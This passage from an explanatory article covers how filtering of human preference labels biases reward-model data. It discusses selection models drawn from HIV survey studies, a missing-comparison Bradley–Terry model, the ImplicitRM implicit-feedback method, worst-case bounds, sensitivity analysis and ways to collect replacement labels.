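| 100% | 30% |

The team would observe only the first three rows and would estimate the fourth from the fitted model. If the share had stayed the same at every budget, the fitted model would indicate that the filter wasn't selecting on preference.

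A team that can set random budgets can usually keep a random sample of rejected pairs instead, and should, because that is simpler and doesn't assume a bell curve. Budgets are more useful when the filter belongs to a vendor who won't give access to it but will deliver different volumes, or when past budgets varied for unrelated reasons, such as a storage limit.

However, past variation in budgets is less trustworthy than a lottery. If budgets were tight during exam season, the batches with low retention would contain more students, who may have different preferences. The team should check that prompts and annotators are similar across budgets. It should also randomise within a training round, because the budget in one round affects the next model and its responses.

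A hard percentile cut can also make the method fail. In the medical example, every label for the same answer has the same margin. Keeping the top 50% or 70% leaves no labels for the detailed answer, while keeping the top 90% leaves 22%. A team that tried only the two lower budgets would see zero and could conclude that nobody wants detail. At least one budget should be close to 100%.

### How the method has worked in surveys

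Nobody seems to have fitted this model to a filtered preference dataset, so the closest evidence comes from health surveys. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) examines HIV testing in rural South Africa, where only 45% of the women contacted agreed to a test. Of those tested, 27% were HIV positive. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics raised the estimate only to 28%.

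The researchers' selection variables were the interviewer's identity and a food voucher that some households received late in the survey. Both affected whether people took the test, and neither should affect whether they had HIV. The resulting estimate was 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 41%. Using either variable alone gave similar figures for women (37% and 39%). This is reassuring, but the true figure is unknown because nobody tested the women who refused.

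The results for men were much less stable. The estimate was 21% with interviewers as the selection variable and 33% (interval 19% to 46%) with the voucher. The voucher wasn't randomly assigned either. McGovern and colleagues describe a randomised incentive as the ideal selection variable, and a random processing budget would have the same advantage.

In *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015) warn that the method often fails to converge when ρ is near −1 or +1. It may also give an absurd estimate, such as that everyone who refused the test has HIV. They add that the usual standard errors are too small, and recommend repeating the whole estimation on resampled data. The difficulty with strong correlations is a serious concern for preference filters, because a margin filter reads the label directly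 and is therefore likely to produce a much stronger correlation than a person's decision to refuse a blood test.

### Models of missing comparisons

Statisticians have also built missing answers into the Bradley–Terry model itself. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, model each person's answers together with a record of which comparisons they skipped. In slides on the software package *prefmod*, Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011) give the equation for a missing answer. With *y* equal to +1 if the person prefers the detailed answer and −1 if they prefer the short one, it is

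$$P(\text{missing} \mid y) = \frac{e^{\,\alpha + \delta y}}{1 + e^{\,\alpha + \delta y}}$$

If δ is zero, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on the preference. Otherwise, the odds that a label is missing are *e*^(2δ) times as high for one preference as for the other. The earlier soft filter dropped 80% of the labels for the detailed answer and 20% of those for the short one, so the odds of a missing label were 4 and 0.25. Their ratio is 16, so δ is 1.39.

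The model estimates δ from each person's other answers. If somebody compared A with B and A with C but skipped B with C, the model takes the probability of each possible answer to the skipped question, multiplies it by the chance that that answer would go missing, and adds the results. This works when many people judge the same few items. Most preference datasets give each annotator different texts, so the method would suit only a subset in which the same people had judged the same responses.

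In a survey about five qualities of a good teacher, Dittrich and colleagues found little evidence that missing answers depended on preference. That result is weak evidence about filters, because people often skip questions by accident. In one dataset that Cattelan reviews, 91 of 303 students overlooked the comparison between universities in Paris and Milan.

### Users who give no feedback

Preferences can also go unrecorded when satisfied users don't react. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model on actions such as copying or sharing a response. They assume that a user copies a response only if the user likes it and is inclined to act. A user may therefore have liked a response without copying it.

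Two small networks estimate the probability *p* that the user likes the response and the probability *t* that the user acts. For an uncopied response, the chance that the user liked it is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

With *p* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.5, this is 43%. ImplicitRM trains the preference network to treat the response as 43% liked, updates both networks and repeats. The paper proves that the resulting loss is correct on average if these probabilities are correct.

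But that condition is hard to meet, because the data show only how often users copy a response, which is *p* times *t*. Swapping the two values lowers the chance that an uncopied response was liked to 29%, but the copying rate stays at 30%, so copying data alone can't show which value is which.

The derivation also assumes that, for a given text, whether readers act is unrelated to whether they like it, and that copying always means approval. The first assumption could easily fail when groups of readers differ. If physicians like detailed answers but rarely copy anything, most of those who copy will be patients, and the method may underestimate how many readers like detail.

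The team tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels by hiding most of the information and simulating users' actions. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained, where 1 is perfect. The naive method treats every uncopied response as disliked.

| Dataset | Naive method | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
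| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gain over the naive method is large, especially when few satisfied users acted, but the gain over the best existing alternative is only 0.03 to 0.05. In the simulation, the chance of acting depended on the true label, which seems to conflict with the assumption that acting and liking are unrelated. No real users took part, so the results don't show how well the assumptions describe people.

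### Bounds without a selection model

When no selection model is credible, a team can still calculate the range of answers that the data allow. In the medical example, the hard cut kept all 7,000 labels for the short answer (A) and deleted all 3,000 for the detailed one (B). What the team can infer from the 7,000 remaining labels depends on what else it knows:

| What the team knows | Possible share for A among all 10,000 labels |
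|---|---|
| The rule and the number dropped | 70% |
| Only the number dropped | 70% to 100% |
| Neither | Almost 0% to 100% |

In the first row, the missing labels must all have favoured B, because the rule could only have deleted labels for B. In the second row, the deleted labels could all have favoured A, all have favoured B, or been a mix of the two. In the third row, the filter might have deleted ten B labels or ten million, and we can't use the kept data to put a useful limit on the number.

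More generally, if a filter keeps a share *r* of the labels and a share *a* of those favour A, the overall share for A lies between

$$ra \quad\text{and}\quad ra + (1-r)$$

The width of this range equals the share of labels dropped, so collecting more data through the same filter doesn't narrow it. For the women in the South African survey, the bounds ran from 12% to 68%, including sampling error. McGovern and colleagues call this too wide to be informative.

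The number of labels dropped has to be counted for the question at hand, because a filter that removed 30% of the whole dataset could still have removed 90% of the medical labels.

Wide bounds can still be enough to make a decision. The soft filter kept 5,600 labels for A and 600 for B and dropped 3,800, so A's share of all labels lies between 56% and 94%. The team can be certain that most labels favoured A, even though it can't tell how large the majority is.

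### How different the dropped pairs would have to be

If the bounds include both possible conclusions, a sensitivity analysis asks how unusual the dropped labels would have to be to reverse the one the team has drawn. Suppose a filter kept 4,000 of 10,000 labels, of which 3,000 favour A and 1,000 favour B. The bounds are 30% and 90%, so the majority could go either way. A's majority disappears if the share of dropped labels that favour A is at or below

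$$\frac{0.5 - ra}{1 - r} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{0.6} = 33\%$$

The same threshold can be expressed through the filter's behaviour, using *e*^(2δ) from the model of missing comparisons. Instead of trying to estimate δ, the team sets it to several values and sees what follows:

| Odds of deletion for B labels, relative to A labels | A's share of the dropped labels | A's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
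| 1 (no selection on the label) | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 66% |
| 4 | 43% | 56% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 (as in the soft filter) | 16% | 39% |

The conclusion reverses only if the odds of deletion are more than six times as high for B labels as for A labels. The soft filter's ratio is 16, so a ratio above six is possible. To judge what is realistic, the team could run the most similar available filter on a few hundred fresh labels and count how many of each kind it deletes. If the ratio is around 2, the conclusion is fairly safe. If it is close to 6, more modelling is unlikely to help.

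### When to collect new data

Collecting new labels often takes less work than justifying assumptions about the missing ones. If a team still has the text of the 6,000 dropped pairs, it could collect new labels for a random 400 of them and estimate A's share among the dropped pairs to within about five points. Because the other 4,000 labels are already known, the estimate of the overall share would be accurate to within about three points, whereas the bounds leave a range of 60 points. The new annotators should come from the same population as the original ones, and the new labels must bypass the old filter.

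If the missing responses were never written, neither weighting nor a selection model can help, so new data are the only remedy. Sampling the same model again may not help much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment preference dataset, reports that language models' default responses are too similar to reveal some common human preferences. Its annotators therefore compared responses sampled to differ from one another, which made diverse preferences easier to learn.

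The result also suggests caution about borrowing responses from other developers' models. These responses are cheap and will fill some gaps, but different models may leave out the same kinds of answer. For the gaps that remain, the team should pay people to write responses, preferably people who hold the preference that seems missing. For example, a physician could write the detailed answer she wishes the model had given. Annotators can then compare it with the model's usual answers, ideally after an editor has matched the spelling and formatting, so that they aren't just choosing the more polished text.

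Asking annotators to rank three or more responses is more informative than asking them to compare another isolated pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise labels alone can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed population. For example, half of one population might rank three answers A, B, C while the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six orders might be equally common. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, so full rankings would distinguish the two opposed camps from the wide spread of tastes, but isolated comparisons would not.

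The money should go first to the groups whose labels the filter removed most often, if retention records identify them. Without such records, the target population is the best guide. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recommends the survey practices of setting a quota for each group and recruiting through several channels to reach people the usual ones miss. It also helps to have several people judge the same prompt and to collect many judgements from each person. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, and its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

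Recruiting the right population doesn't guarantee careful labels. The French government runs a public website that collects prompts and preferences in French by having people compare chatbots. Its report, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some visitors may vote without reading both responses carefully, and that length, confidence or emojis may sway them. A team that collects new labels from a neglected group should therefore show some pairs twice, as it would when checking whether a deleted label was a mistake.
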